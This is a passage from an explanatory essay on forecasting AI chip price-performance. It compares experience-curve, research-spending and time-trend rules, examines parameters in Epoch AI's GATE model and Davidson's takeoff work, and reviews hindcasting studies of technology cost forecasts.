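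The modeller's choice of which products to count matters even more. In a hypothetical example, the chip industry has made 1,000 million wafers to date and makes another 100 million a year. AI accelerators, the chips built for AI work, have used two million of those wafers and use one million a year. If AI companies then order ten times as many accelerators and the industry adds capacity to supply them, accelerators will have used 12 million wafers after a year instead of three million, which is two extra doublings. The industry's total will be 1,109 million instead of 1,100 million, less than 1% higher.

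With w = 0.32, the surge leaves H 56% higher than it would have been without it if cumulative production includes only accelerators, and 0.3% higher if it includes all wafers. Modellers could therefore accept every learning-rate estimate above and still disagree about whether AI demand affects the price of computation.

Which chips to include in cumulative production depends on how much manufacturers learn from making each kind. Goldberg and colleagues define a technology by wafer size and the width of the circuit lines, so in their model a foundry learns as much from a wafer of phone chips as from a wafer of AI chips made with the same process. For the processor silicon, a count of accelerators alone is therefore too narrow, and a count of all semiconductors is too broad because wafers made with other processes add only a fraction as much learning. Counting accelerators separately makes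 more sense for steps that few other products need, such as mounting stacks of fast memory beside the processor. These steps could matter more than the wafers, since memory and the other parts besides the processor silicon make up $5,500 of the B200's $6,400 production cost.

The starting total is another source of error. Counting graphics chips for games as earlier experience gives the AI chip industry a large starting total, so a given number of new accelerators adds fewer doublings. If those chips are left out, the industry started from almost nothing and should have learned very fast in its first years.

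FLOP is the most convenient unit because AI growth models already include computing capacity, but it is harder to defend as a measure of experience. If designers add a 4-bit number format that doubles a chip's operations per second, cumulative production measured in FLOP grows twice as fast without adding any manufacturing experience.

### When experience is counted in FLOP

Counting in FLOP also creates a feedback between price and experience. Let Q be the cumulative computing capacity produced, S the yearly spending on chips and a a constant. The production rule is

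H = a · Q^w

and each year's spending adds capacity at the current price:

dQ/dt = S · H = a · S · Q^w.

To solve this, divide by Q^w and integrate over time. Let C be cumulative spending since the start. If the initial stock is small enough to ignore,

Q^(1−w) = (1 − w) · a · C.

Raising both sides to the power w/(1 − w) gives Q^w, so

H ∝ C^(w/(1−w)).

For w between 0 and 1, H therefore rises more steeply with cumulative spending than with cumulative FLOP. If cumulative spending were 1% higher, buyers would have 1% more FLOP at unchanged prices. But the extra experience raises H by w%, so the same money buys another w%, which raises H again. In total, FLOP rises by (1 + w + w² + …)%, or 1/(1 − w)%, and H rises by w/(1 − w)%.

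| w (experience in FLOP) | Learning rate | Power of cumulative spending | H after cumulative spending doubles |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 13% | 0.25 | 1.19 times |
| 0.32 | 20% | 0.47 | 1.39 times |
| 0.5 | 29% | 1 | 2 times |
| 0.7 | 38% | 2.33 | 5 times |
| 0.9 | 46% | 9 | 512 times |

Small errors in w therefore become larger errors in the forecast. Dean's growth rates imply w = 0.37 and a power of 0.60. The exponent for chip area is also 0.60, because the cost per unit of area is constant in this example and cumulative spending therefore grows in step with cumulative area. Epoch AI's figures for recent years, with H growing 49% a year and the computing power sold growing about 2.5-fold, imply w of about 0.44 and a power of about 0.77. Doubling cumulative spending would then raise H by 71% instead of 52%. Both calculations assume that the production rule is true and that nothing else raised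 H, so they can estimate w but can't be used as evidence for the rule.

The initial stock matters over shorter periods. With H₀ and Q₀ as the starting values, the full solution is

H/H₀ = [1 + (1 − w) · C · H₀/Q₀]^(w/(1−w)).

Q₀/H₀ is the cost of buying all the capacity made so far at today's price. Spending much less than that has little effect on H. With w = 0.32, spending that sum raises H by 28%.

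As w approaches 1, the power w/(1 − w) grows without limit. At w = 1, which means a learning rate of 50%, the power law becomes an exponential. A constant budget then makes H grow at a constant yearly rate, as under the calendar-time rule, except that doubling the budget doubles the rate. When w is above 1, price-performance in the equation becomes infinite after a finite amount of spending. With w = 1.5, that amount is only twice the cost of replacing the existing stock. A model with w above 1 would need a ceiling on H like the one in *GATE*.

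The estimates for chips are well below 1, so the feedback on its own speeds up progress without making it explosive. In a growth model, though, spending on chips (S) rises with output, so it also responds to H. Together, the two loops can produce much faster growth than the formula implies for a given path of spending.

### Who applies the rule to AI hardware

Neither *GATE* nor the AI forecasts described earlier use cumulative production to set H. The rule is more popular with investors and in informal discussion. For example, ARK Invest, an American investment firm, uses Wright's law to forecast the falling cost of AI training, though this isn't evidence that the law works for AI chips.

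Contributors to online forums about AI go further and argue that Moore's law is an instance of Wright's law. They say chips improved at a steady rate because exponentially growing demand made cumulative production grow at a steady rate. One forum argument is that AI's share of chip production must level off because it can't exceed 100%, but that total production can keep growing exponentially, as it has for decades. Experience with AI chips would then accumulate more slowly than during the recent boom, at about the pace of the whole industry, and H would improve more slowly too. This conclusion depends on counting only AI chips. If experience making any chip counts equally, the boom added little to total experience, so its end would do little to slow improvement in H.

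## The case that price-performance is a return to research spending

Every lasting gain in FLOP per dollar needs engineers to design a better chip or a better way of making one. Nvidia, for example, has added circuits for 16-bit arithmetic to its GPUs, along with Tensor Cores, which handle the matrix multiplications in AI models. *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* describes such specialisation as a way to keep performance improving, at least temporarily. Designing a circuit costs the same whether Nvidia sells a thousand chips or a million, and every later chip can use the design. Supporters of the R&D rule therefore expect H to follow the total amount of research, and think chip sales matter mainly because they fund that research.

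### From national economies to Moore's law

Economists developed the R&D rule to explain growth in whole countries. In growth models from around 1990, doubling the number of researchers doubled the growth rate of productivity. Charles Jones objected in 1995 that the United States had about five times as many research scientists and engineers in the late 1980s as in 1950, yet its productivity wasn't growing any faster. In his own model, past progress can make further progress harder, which the R&D rule represents with a positive φ. Growth then stays constant only if research keeps increasing.

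*Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones, Van Reenen and Webb, 2020) tests this idea on Moore's law. It adds up the research spending of chipmakers and equipment makers, then divides it by the wage of highly skilled workers to get a rough count of researchers. This count grew about 18-fold between 1971 and 2014, or 6.8% a year, while the number of transistors on a chip kept growing about 35% a year. Each researcher therefore contributed about one eighteenth as much to the growth rate in 2014 as in 1971.

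Research productivity fell 18-fold, but that is small relative to how much chips improved, so spending more on research could still speed up progress. Transistor counts grew 35% a year for 43 years, which multiplied them by over three million. Research productivity therefore fell only about 13% each time transistor counts doubled. If twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast (λ = 1), then φ is 6.8/35, or about 0.19.

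### How the equation works

The R&D rule is

growth rate of H = θ · H^(−φ) · I^λ

With λ = 0.5, a company that employs four times as many engineers makes progress only twice as fast. The original team would make the same progress in two years as the larger team makes in one, for half the total wages. Larger programmes yield less per engineer because teams duplicate each other's work and some experiments have to wait for the results of others.

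Tom Davidson's Full Takeoff Model, a 2023 model of how fast AI could automate work, includes a similar exponent called the "parallelization penalty". A commenter quoted in *Review report of Davidson on takeoff speeds 2023* objects that the name refers only to simultaneous work, while the formula seems to cover more. The distinction matters when AIs do the research, because they might coordinate better than people but would still have to wait for the same experiments.

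Growing research speeds up progress, while a positive φ slows it down. Take λ = 1 and φ = 0.2, with research growing 5% a year and H growing 25% a year. The extra research raises the growth rate by 5% (from 25% to 26.25%, say). Meanwhile the 25% rise in H lowers it by 0.2 × 25% = 5%. The two effects cancel, so growth stays at 25%. In general they cancel when φ times the growth of H equals λ times the growth of research, which gives

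long-run growth of H = (λ/φ) × growth of research spending.

With λ = 1, the rule also becomes a power law. Multiplying both sides by φ · H^φ and integrating over time gives

H^φ = φ · θ · R

Here R is cumulative research, the sum of I over the years, or of I^λ if λ is below 1. The equation omits a constant that matters only near the start. H is then proportional to R^(1/φ), so the research return r, the number of doublings of H per doubling of R, equals 1/φ. The production rule has the same form with cumulative production in place of R, and the two rules are hard to tell apart if chipmakers spend a fixed share of sales on research.

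With φ = 0.2, r is 5, so doubling cumulative research multiplies H by 2^5, or 32. If H grows 28% a year now, cumulative research equals about 18 years of spending at today's rate. If the industry froze its budget, the total would take about 18 years to double, and H would then be growing only 14% a year.

The long-run formula depends only on the ratio λ/φ, so it can't tell a modeller how soon faster research pays off. Suppose λ/φ is 5.2, and research has been growing 5% a year for long enough that H grows 26% a year. Research growth then rises to 17% a year. Eventually H will grow 88% a year whatever the value of λ, but the next ten years look very different:

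| λ | φ | Growth of H in year ten | H after ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.192 | 61% | 79 times |
| 0.4 | 0.077 | 40% | 26 times |
| 0.14 | 0.027 | 31% | 17 times |
| Research growth stays at 5% | – | 26% | 13 times |

The growth rate takes about nine years to get halfway from 26% to 88% if λ = 1, and about 62 years if λ = 0.14. Over a decade, λ matters more than λ/φ, though forecasters often quote only the ratio.

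### Davidson's estimate

Davidson estimated the ratio of 5.2 for hardware from GPU data for 2006 to 2022, and *GATE* gives his range as about 4.3 to 7.1. According to Epoch AI's documentation for the model, he divided the growth rate of FLOP per dollar, taken from Cotra, by the growth rate of cumulative inflation-adjusted research spending, taken from Bloom and colleagues.

Davidson's *Takeoff speeds report* gives Cotra's growth rate as 28% a year. Dividing that by 5.2 implies that cumulative research grew about 5.4% a year. Bloom and colleagues' data end in 2014, so the input for later years must come from an extrapolation or another source.

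The report's main question is how long AI would take to go from being able to automate 20% of cognitive tasks to all of them. Davidson's best guess, before he allows for how much computation full automation would require, is that closing this gap takes about 10,000 times more training computation, adjusted for better algorithms. In Cotra's forecast, hardware, algorithms and spending each contribute about 28% a year at first, and closing the gap would take 11 years. If H grew 88% a year instead, it would take only about six and a half. But the table shows that even a large rise in research growth would take many years to raise H's growth to that rate, and AI might cover most of the gap before then. A high research return shortens the transition much less when λ is low.

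### The parameters in GATE

*GATE* starts with research spending of $100 billion a year and H growing 27.5% a year. It sets λ at 0.14 and φ at 0.0769. Doubling the research budget then multiplies the growth rate by 2^0.14 = 1.10, raising it from 27.5% to about 30%.

The figure of 0.14 is the product of two exponents, 0.35 and 0.4. The first reflects Epoch AI's assumption that extra spending partly goes into higher pay and other costs, so doubling the budget raises research effort by only about 27%. The second, λ, reflects diminishing returns to that effort, and Epoch AI takes it from research on Stockfish, a chess program. Epoch AI chose Stockfish because it had by far the best data, but writing a chess program has little in common with developing a chip factory's next process. Chip research needs expensive equipment and years of testing, so its λ could be quite different.

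The ratio of λ to φ is 0.14/0.0769, or about 1.8, although *GATE*'s appendix cites Davidson's 5.2 as its source. *GATE* calculates φ as 0.4/5.2, where 0.4 is the exponent for research effort. It then multiplies λ by the 0.35 but leaves φ unchanged, which reduces the ratio to 0.35 times 5.2. With these values, 5% yearly growth in research spending would support only 9% yearly growth in H in the long run. Keeping H growing at 27.5% would require research spending to grow 15% a year.

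Epoch AI's current documentation sets the ratio at 5.2 directly. It keeps λ at 0.14, which implies φ is about 0.027. Research spending then has to grow only 5.3% a year to keep H growing at its initial rate, assuming H is still far from its ceiling.

The original 1.8 wasn't necessarily a mistake. If Davidson's 5.2 measures the return to researchers, and the number of researchers grows proportionally less than spending, then the return to dollars should be lower than 5.2. If 5.2 already measures the return to inflation-adjusted dollars, as the documentation says, *GATE* originally counted the effect of higher wages twice. Bloom and colleagues divided spending by wages, which supports the first reading. Still, an exponent of 0.35 seems too low for a long-run adjustment. As an illustration, if skilled wages outpaced inflation by one percentage point a year, 6.8% growth in researchers would have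 required 7.8% growth in inflation-adjusted spending. The exponent would then be 6.8/7.8, or about 0.87, and the return to dollars would be 4.5. An exponent of 0.35 better describes a sudden surge in spending, when companies compete for the same few engineers.

Correcting the ratio changes the ten-year forecast only modestly. If research spending grows 17% a year from *GATE*'s starting point, H rises about 16-fold with the original parameters and 20-fold with the new ones, ignoring the ceiling. The calendar-time rule at 27.5% gives a 15.6-fold rise. With λ at 0.14, a forecast of H from *GATE*'s equation barely differs from an extrapolation of the old trend, even though the equation includes research spending.

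The low λ also makes faster progress expensive. If companies and governments spent $1 trillion a year on hardware research for ten years instead of $100 billion, H would rise 37-fold instead of 14-fold under the new parameters. The extra $9 trillion would buy 2.6 times as much computation per dollar. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how much they spend on chips. *GATE* treats chip spending as a separate investment with its own added costs for rapid expansion.

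Growth in *GATE* also slows as H approaches its ceiling, 100,000 times the starting level. The model multiplies the growth rate by the share of the distance to the ceiling that remains, measured in factors of ten. After H has risen 100-fold, three of the five factors of ten remain, so growth is 40% lower than it would be without the ceiling. The same rise lowers growth by 30% through the original φ and by 12% through the new one. In the current version, the slowdown therefore comes mostly from an assumed physical limit rather than from the measured difficulty of chip research.

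In *GATE*, an imaginary planner chooses the research budget that is best for consumers over the long run. Real companies have less reason to invest because competitors and customers receive part of the benefit. Epoch AI provides an optional setting that accounts for this by dividing research investment by a constant when calculating its marginal effect on growth. Epoch AI calls the setting quite conservative because it also reduces the benefit to society.

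### When AI does the research

Of the three rules, only the R&D rule directly describes how AI could do the research that improves the chips it runs on. *Is Automating AI Research Enough for a Growth Explosion?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2025) builds a growth model around this possibility. Better chips provide more AI labour, some of this labour goes into hardware research, and the research produces better chips.

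Let f be the share of hardware research tasks that AI performs. When H doubles, the same spending on chips provides twice as much AI labour, which increases research by f doublings. With a research return of r, this eventually adds r × f doublings of H. If r × f exceeds 1, each round of improvement is larger than the previous one, and growth in the model becomes infinite in finite time.

Davidson and colleagues use r = 5 for hardware, citing Bloom and colleagues. At that value, AI would have to perform more than 20% of hardware research tasks for this loop to explode without help from other sectors. With *GATE*'s original ratio of 1.8, the threshold would be 55%.

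The complete model also has loops through software, general technology and the production of ordinary goods. Its condition for an explosion, with rounded coefficients, is

0.5 · f_A + f_Y + f_S + 5 · f_h > 1

The four shares are the fractions of tasks that AI performs in general research (f_A), production of goods (f_Y), software research (f_S) and hardware research (f_h). Hardware has by far the largest coefficient because its research return is so high. Davidson and colleagues put the return for technology across the whole economy at 0.32, so doubling research eventually raises productivity by only 25%. If AI performed the same share of tasks in all four areas, a share of 13% would be enough for an explosion. Lowering the hardware coefficient from 5 to 1.8 would raise that threshold to 23%, and leaving out the hardware loop would raise it to 40%.

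These thresholds show how much depends on one parameter, but not when growth would speed up. An economy just above the threshold could take a very long time to accelerate noticeably. In the model, any input can substitute for any other, so enough AI labour can make up for a shortage of test equipment or electricity. Real hardware research has stages that more labour can't shorten much, such as waiting for a factory to process test wafers. Davidson and colleagues list several limitations, including the quality of their parameter estimates and the omission of bottlenecks, construction delays and learning by doing.

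They define hardware quality as computation per chip. This matches H only if the price of a chip stays the same, but Nvidia's top chips have become several times more expensive. The research return for computation per dollar is therefore lower than for computation per chip, so a modeller who uses 5 for both will place the explosion threshold too low.

### Whose research counts

Estimating the return to research spending requires a list of the organisations whose work improves AI chips. The $100 billion figure in *GATE* starts from the 2022 research budgets of five companies: Intel ($17.5 billion), TSMC ($5.5 billion), Nvidia ($5.3 billion), AMD ($5 billion) and ASML ($3.4 billion), the Dutch maker of lithography machines. Epoch AI then assumes that about 100 companies do significant hardware research, and that the second-largest research budget is half of Intel's, the third-largest is a third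 of it, and so on. The total is about $90 billion. Epoch AI rounds this up and allows for an error of a factor of ten either way.

Intel accounts for almost half of the five companies' spending, but much of its research goes into processors for laptops and ordinary servers. None of the five is a major memory maker, although memory makes up almost half of the B200's production cost. An error in the $100 billion figure doesn't change *GATE*'s forecast as long as research spending keeps the same growth rate, because Epoch AI adjusts θ to match the initial growth of H. But it does change the cost of speeding up progress. If the true figure is $30 billion, doubling research costs an extra $30 billion a year instead of $100 billion.

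The estimated return to research depends more on growth in spending than on its level, so the worst errors come from research that moves between companies. *The Federal Partnership with U.S. Industry in U.S. Computer Research* examines whether much research moved from computer manufacturing to the semiconductor industry. If it did, chipmakers' research budgets grew faster than research as a whole, and a return estimated from those budgets is too low. Google's move into designing its own AI chips could cause the opposite error today, because a list of traditional chip companies would miss its research. Company accounts also leave out research that governments pay for and carry out elsewhere.

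Some of a chip company's research doesn't affect measured H, so counting the whole research budget makes the return look too low. *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* describes software libraries that Nvidia has developed to help AI programs run faster on its GPUs. Better libraries let users get closer to a chip's peak speed but don't raise the peak, which is the speed used to calculate FLOP per dollar. Epoch AI's *Trends in GPU price performance* uses 32-bit speeds for all 470 of its GPUs, so its trend also leaves out the extra gains from Nvidia's work on 16-bit arithmetic.

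### A return from two growth rates

Davidson's 5.2 comes from dividing one growth rate by another. Because research has grown slowly, a small error in its growth rate changes the result a lot. With H growing 28% a year:

| Growth of cumulative research | Research return r | H after cumulative research doubles |
|---|---|---|
| 4% | 7.0 | 128 times |
| 5.4% | 5.2 | 37 times |
| 6.8% | 4.1 | 17 times |
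| 9% | 3.1 | 9 times |

Even the choice of whether to divide research spending by consumer prices or skilled wages could move the result from one row towards the next. The return also depends on the measure of progress. If the number of researchers grew 6.8% a year, as Bloom and colleagues estimate, the return is 5.1 for transistors per chip, which grew 35% a year, but 4.1 for a measure that grew 28% a year.

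The division also attributes all the improvement in H to research. If ten percentage points of the 28% came from factory learning, larger factories or advances in other fields, the remaining 18 would imply a return of 3.3. But the estimate doesn't require research budgets to have grown independently of progress. If chipmakers spent whatever their roadmaps required, their spending would still measure how much research each doubling needed, provided that research produced the improvement.

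Two steady growth rates determine the ratio λ/φ but not λ and φ separately. An industry with λ = 1 and φ = 0.19 would have produced almost the same history as one with λ = 0.14 and φ = 0.027. To estimate them separately, a researcher would need data from a period when research spending suddenly rose or fell, and would have to allow for the years between starting a project and selling the chip. The R&D rule has no such delay. In *GATE*, a larger research budget immediately starts to speed up hardware progress, so the model would show the benefits of a spending surge too early even with the right parameters.

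At 5.4% a year, cumulative research would have risen 2.4-fold between 2006 and 2022, a little more than one doubling. Models in which AI takes over hardware research apply the estimated return to increases in research many times larger than that. Bloom and colleagues' longer series is a better basis for such forecasts because it covers an 18-fold rise in research effort, or about four doublings. But the series measures transistors per chip instead of computation per dollar, and it covers research done by people, not AI.

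## Which rule has forecast technology costs best

A rule can fit past prices closely and still forecast badly, so researchers check the rules by hindcasting. They fit each rule to data up to a past date, forecast the years that followed and compare the forecasts with the actual costs.

Suppose a device cost $100 in 2000 and $50 in 2005, while cumulative production rose from 1,000 to 4,000. Under the calendar-time rule, cost halves every five years, so the forecast for 2010 is $25. Under the production rule, two doublings of cumulative production halved the cost, so each doubling cuts it by 29%. If cumulative production reaches 8,000 by 2010, the forecast is $35. If the actual cost in 2010 were $32, the production rule's forecast would be about 10% too high and the calendar-time rule's forecast 22% too low. The comparison isn't quite fair, because the production rule used a production figure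 for 2010 that nobody had in 2005.

A single forecast is weak evidence, so researchers make forecasts for many technologies and from every possible starting year. They usually measure errors in logarithms, so forecasting twice the true cost and forecasting half of it count as errors of the same size.

### Six formulas and 62 technologies

*Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (Nagy, Farmer and colleagues, 2013) compared six formulas on 62 technologies, including chemicals, energy equipment and computer hardware. Nagy and colleagues used every series they could find with at least ten consecutive years of data on both production and inflation-adjusted cost or price. The longest series covered 39 years.

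In the table, q is the year's production and x is cumulative production including that year.

| Formula | What the logarithm of unit cost depends on |
|---|---|
| Calendar-time rule | the year |
| Production rule | log x |
| Production rule with a one-year lag | log (x − q) |
| Goddard | log q |
| Sinclair, Klepper and Cohen | log q and log (x − q) |
| Nordhaus | the year and log x |

Goddard's formula describes pure economies of scale. Cost depends only on how much the industry makes in a given year, so it rises again if output falls. Sinclair, Klepper and Cohen, who studied a large chemical producer, combined scale with experience. Nordhaus combined experience with a time trend.

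Nagy and colleagues dropped Nordhaus's formula from the final comparison because it fitted past data well but produced large and erratic forecast errors, which is typical of overfitting. For example, if cumulative production grows 10% a year and cost falls 3% a year, a production exponent of 0.3 with no time trend fits perfectly, but so does an exponent of 1.3 with a time trend that raises cost by 10% a year. Small random movements in the data can push the regression towards either. If production growth then slows to 5%, the first fit implies that cost will fall 1.5% a year, while the second implies that it will rise 3.5% a year.

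Comparing the other five formulas was harder than averaging their errors. Errors grow with the length of the forecast, long series provide many more forecasts than short ones, and some technologies are easier to forecast than others. Nagy and colleagues handled this with a mixed-effects model, which estimates an average for each formula and lets each technology deviate from it:

root error = (α_f + α_d) + (β_f + β_d) × years ahead

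The root error is the square root of the absolute forecast error, measured in base-10 logarithms. For formula f, α_f is the starting root error and β_f is the amount added each year. For technology d, α_d and β_d raise or lower those two numbers. Fitting a separate line to each combination of technology and formula would have taken 620 parameters. Nagy and colleagues needed only 16 because they treated the technology adjustments as random draws from one distribution. They also allowed for correlated errors among forecasts with nearby starting or target years.

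They fitted the model to 37,745 errors. The starting error was between 0.16 and 0.19 for all five formulas, and the yearly increase was between 0.024 and 0.028. Using the middle of each range, the root error converts into prices as follows:

| Years ahead | Root error | Typical ratio between forecast and actual cost |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | 1.10 |
| 5 | 0.31 | 1.24 |
| 10 | 0.44 | 1.55 |
| 20 | 0.70 | 3.0 |

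The production rule gave the best forecasts, and the calendar-time rule was nearly as accurate. Errors grew faster under the calendar-time rule than under the production rule, but the difference was only borderline statistically significant. Goddard's formula had a significantly larger starting error than any other, so it did worse at short horizons. The errors of the Sinclair, Klepper and Cohen formula grew significantly faster than those of the production rule, which Nagy and colleagues attribute to its extra parameter.

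"Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress" concludes from Goddard's poor short-term results that cumulative production contains information that yearly production doesn't, which suggests that industries learn as well as benefit from scale. But Goddard's formula wasn't much worse overall, so scale probably matters too. The data can't clearly separate the two explanations, because that would require substantial falls in yearly output, and few of the 62 technologies ever had one.

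The formula mattered much less than the technology being forecast. At ten years, differences in starting error between formulas change the typical ratio only from 1.5 to 1.6, while differences between technologies change it from 1.3 to 2.3. Beer, sodium, refined cane sugar and aluminium were among the easiest to forecast. How erratic computing costs have been is therefore a better guide to how far to trust a forecast of H than the ranking of the rules.

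### Starting from the latest price

Nagy and colleagues made each forecast from a fitted trend line, even if the latest cost was far from it. Solar electricity, for instance, had recently cost more than its trend line implied, so their forecast included a sharp drop in the first year. Farmer and Lafond tested the calendar-time rule with forecasts that start from the latest cost, and found these more accurate on average, especially over short periods.

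They began with 66 technologies and kept the 53 whose costs had fallen by a statistically significant amount. Most of the series were short, so they estimated each trend from only five yearly changes in cost. This left enough later data for 6,391 forecasts up to 20 years ahead.

Farmer and Lafond also worked out how large the errors should be if yearly shocks are random and independent. Let K be the estimated size of a typical yearly shock, m the number of yearly changes used to estimate the trend and τ (tau) the number of years ahead. Then

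average of (error / K)² = (m − 1)/(m − 3) × (τ + τ²/m)

The first τ accounts for the new shock that each future year adds. The term τ²/m accounts for error in estimating the trend, which the forecast repeats every year. The fraction in front accounts for error in estimating K. With five yearly changes of data, the typical error ten years ahead is √60 times K, or about 7.7K. With 33, as in Farmer and Lafond's solar forecast, it is about 3.7K.

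Errors in the hindcasts grew with the horizon much as the formula predicts, but the squared errors were about twice as large as it predicts. The likely reason is that one year of unusually fast progress tends to follow another, so shocks add up instead of partly cancelling. When Farmer and Lafond allowed for this with a single correlation parameter for all technologies, the predicted errors matched the actual ones across the whole 20 years. They chose the parameter to produce that match, but it was far from certain that one value would work at every horizon.

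Forecast errors also fell as the number of yearly changes used rose from 4 to 16, as expected if trends are stable. This supports using long price series rather than short recent ones. Epoch AI's sales-weighted series for AI chips covers 2023 to 2025 and contains only two yearly changes, while the error formula requires at least four.

Costs tended to fall more slowly than forecast at horizons beyond 11 years, although this evidence comes from fewer technologies. The tests may also overstate the method's accuracy, because Farmer and Lafond chose technologies that had improved over the whole period. Someone forecasting partway through wouldn't have known which trends would stall. Farmer and Lafond left out 13 series, including nuclear electricity, whose cost rose by about 13% a year.

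### The production rule in the same kind of test

Lafond, Bailey and colleagues (2017), in *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?*, gave the production rule the same treatment. They started each forecast from the latest cost and then applied

change in log cost = −w × change in log cumulative production + shock

They used 51 of Farmer and Lafond's 53 technologies, leaving out DNA sequencing, which had no production data, and electric ranges, whose production hadn't grown. For each technology, they divided the errors under both rules by the same K to make the results comparable.

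The two rules' forecasts usually erred in the same direction and by a similar amount. The production rule was slightly more accurate, mainly at the longest horizons, where there were few forecasts to compare. Lafond and colleagues attribute the rules' similar accuracy to the steady exponential growth of cumulative production in most of their series.

According to Lafond and colleagues, an earlier study by Alberth in 2008 found a much larger difference, concluding that experience curves were vastly superior to a time trend. Alberth measured forecast horizons in doublings of cumulative production instead of years. Lafond and colleagues' data and method are closer to those of Nagy and colleagues, so these two later tests agree partly because their designs are similar.

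The data may also be biased towards the production rule. Most of the series come from published experience curves, and many of the chemical series come from a 1972 book by Boston Consulting Group, which promoted experience curves. Researchers and consultants had more reason to publish a series that followed an experience curve than one that didn't.

Another weakness is that few of the series go back to the first unit sold. Lafond and colleagues had to estimate earlier production by assuming it had always grown at its average rate. For milk, whose output grew less than 1% a year, this implies a huge starting cumulative total that takes about a century to double. The estimated learning rate of 83% reflects this method more than actual learning in dairy farming.

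Their error formula has a lesson for anyone forecasting through a boom. If cumulative production grew steadily at one rate in the past and will grow steadily at another, the expected squared error is

K_w² × (τ + (τ²/m) × (future growth / past growth)²)

The production rule's forecasts become less precise when production growth speeds up and more precise when it slows down. Suppose ten years of data are used to forecast the next ten, and K_w is the size of a typical yearly shock under the rule. If cumulative production keeps growing at the same rate, the expected squared error is 20 times K_w². If it grows twice as fast, the expected squared error is 50 times K_w², because any mistake in w applies to twice as many doublings. If it grows half as fast, the expected squared error is 12.5 times K_w².

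### Transistors, memory and disk drives

Lafond and colleagues' data include four kinds of computer hardware. In the table, the "typical shock" is the standard deviation of the yearly cost changes that the rule doesn't explain, so a smaller number means a better fit. The table gives cost declines as continuous rates.

| Technology | Years of data | Yearly fall in cost | Typical shock, calendar-time rule | Typical shock, production rule | Learning rate |
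|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transistors | 38 | 50% | 24% | 23% | 44% |
| DRAM | 37 | 45% | 38% | 38% | 38% |
| Hard disk drives | 19 | 59% | 31% | 36% | 47% |
| Laser diodes | 12 | 29% | 20% | 23% | 17% |

The production rule fits transistors slightly better, the calendar-time rule fits disk drives and laser diodes better, and the two fit DRAM almost equally well. The production rule's small overall lead therefore does not appear in computer hardware. But four technologies are too few to settle which rule is better, and these figures measure fit over the whole series, not forecast accuracy.

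The 38% learning rate for DRAM is almost twice Irwin and Klenow's 20%, which excluded the move to denser generations. The 38% must include that move, because a fall of 45% a year for 37 years cuts cost by a factor of several million, which is possible for a unit of memory but not for a chip. The higher rate is closer to the right one for a model of H, provided the model also measures production in a way that counts better chips as more output.

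None of the four series measures FLOP per dollar. Nagy and colleagues point out that a transistor in a modern circuit may perform quite differently from a separate transistor of earlier decades, so the transistor is also an unreliable unit of comparison. The hardware results are better evidence of how erratic computing costs are than of which rule suits AI chips.

On that question, Farmer and Lafond found a strong pattern across their 53 technologies. Faster improvement came with larger shocks:

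typical yearly shock = 0.02 + 0.76 × yearly rate of improvement

A line relating a technology's rate of improvement to the size of its yearly shocks accounts for 87% of the variation in shock size, though the researchers knew of no reason to expect this relationship in advance. GPU price-performance improved 28% a year from 2006 to 2021, and the line implies yearly shocks of about 23% at that rate. Solar modules had shocks of 15%.

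Combining this with a trend estimated from 15 yearly changes and Farmer and Lafond's allowance for correlated shocks gives a rough error range for H. The central forecast is a 16-fold rise in ten years, and one standard error either way gives a range from 5-fold to 59-fold. That range includes the 55-fold rise that would occur if H kept growing at its faster 2023 to 2025 rate. A model that uses a single value of m without error bars leaves out most of this uncertainty.

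### Simple rules against expert judgement

Forecasters could ask experts instead of using either rule. In *Comparing expert elicitation and model-based probabilistic technology cost forecasts*, Meng, Way and colleagues (2021) compared the two approaches for six energy technologies. They checked 2019 costs against experts' past forecasts and against the forecasts that the calendar-time and production rules would have produced from data available at various past dates.

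The rules' ranges included the actual cost much more often, and their central forecasts were closer to it. But every method underestimated progress in almost all the technologies. Meng and colleagues think the likely cause was structural change across the energy sector, driven by policy and by social and market forces.

Experts were too pessimistic about the cost of wind power. Berkeley Lab, an American national laboratory, surveyed them in 2015, and by 2019–20 actual costs were lower than even the survey's low-cost estimate, to which the experts had given a 10% probability. The lab also estimates that the learning rate for onshore wind averaged 35% to 46% over the most recent five years, two to four times its long-term value. A forecaster who used the production rule with the long-term rate would therefore also have been too pessimistic, even knowing exactly how many turbines companies would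 build.

Progress in energy was faster than forecast, while in Farmer and Lafond's long-range forecasts it was slower than expected. The six energy technologies share the same policies and the same decade, so they provide much less independent evidence than six unrelated technologies would. Their errors therefore don't show that forecasts of H from past trends are generally too low.

Unlike experts, simple rules can't forecast a technology's costs without past data. CMCC's *Recent technology cost forecasts underestimate the pace of technological change*, a summary by an Italian climate research centre, notes that expert judgement is often the only source available for emerging technologies, because nobody has yet collected data on them. Experts can also help apply a simple rule. According to *Experience rates of current and future geothermal power technologies*, Sievert and colleagues (2024)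 asked experts to rate how complex a technology's components were and how much they needed customising, then converted the ratings into learning rates. When they checked the resulting cost ranges against the history of solar panels, onshore wind and concentrated solar power, the overlap was 83% to 100%. This supports their way of choosing a learning rate, but it doesn't show that the production rule forecasts better than its rivals, because the check covered only forecasts based on experience curves.

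Forecasters who agree on a learning rate can still get different answers from the production rule, depending on which production they count. *The structure of technological learning* examines electrolysers, which use electricity to split water into hydrogen and oxygen, and finds that projected costs differ materially depending on whether experience with one design or in one region counts towards the others. A good hindcasting record for one way of counting may not carry over to another, so these tests don't establish whether an AI modeller should count accelerators or all advanced chips.

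### Forecasting production as well as cost

Nagy et al. and Lafond et al. both tested the production rule using the production that actually occurred. A real forecaster would have had to predict that production, and the extra error could easily reverse the ranking.

For solar modules, Lafond and colleagues put the typical yearly shock at 14.5% under the production rule and 15.3% under the calendar-time rule, with w at 0.38. Over ten years, this gives the production rule a small advantage, but any error in forecast production growth affects cost every year, multiplied by w. Ignoring correlation between shocks, a typical error of about five percentage points in the yearly growth of cumulative production is enough to cancel the advantage. A forecaster would have made an error of that size by expecting 27% growth, since cumulative solar production was growing about 32% a year.

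Errors of that size are common. Farmer and Lafond compare a trend extrapolation, in which solar power supplies 20% of the world's energy by 2027, with an optimistic International Energy Agency scenario, in which solar panels generate only 16% of electricity by 2050. Their early work on forecasting production suggested that production is more likely than cost to depart systematically from exponential growth.

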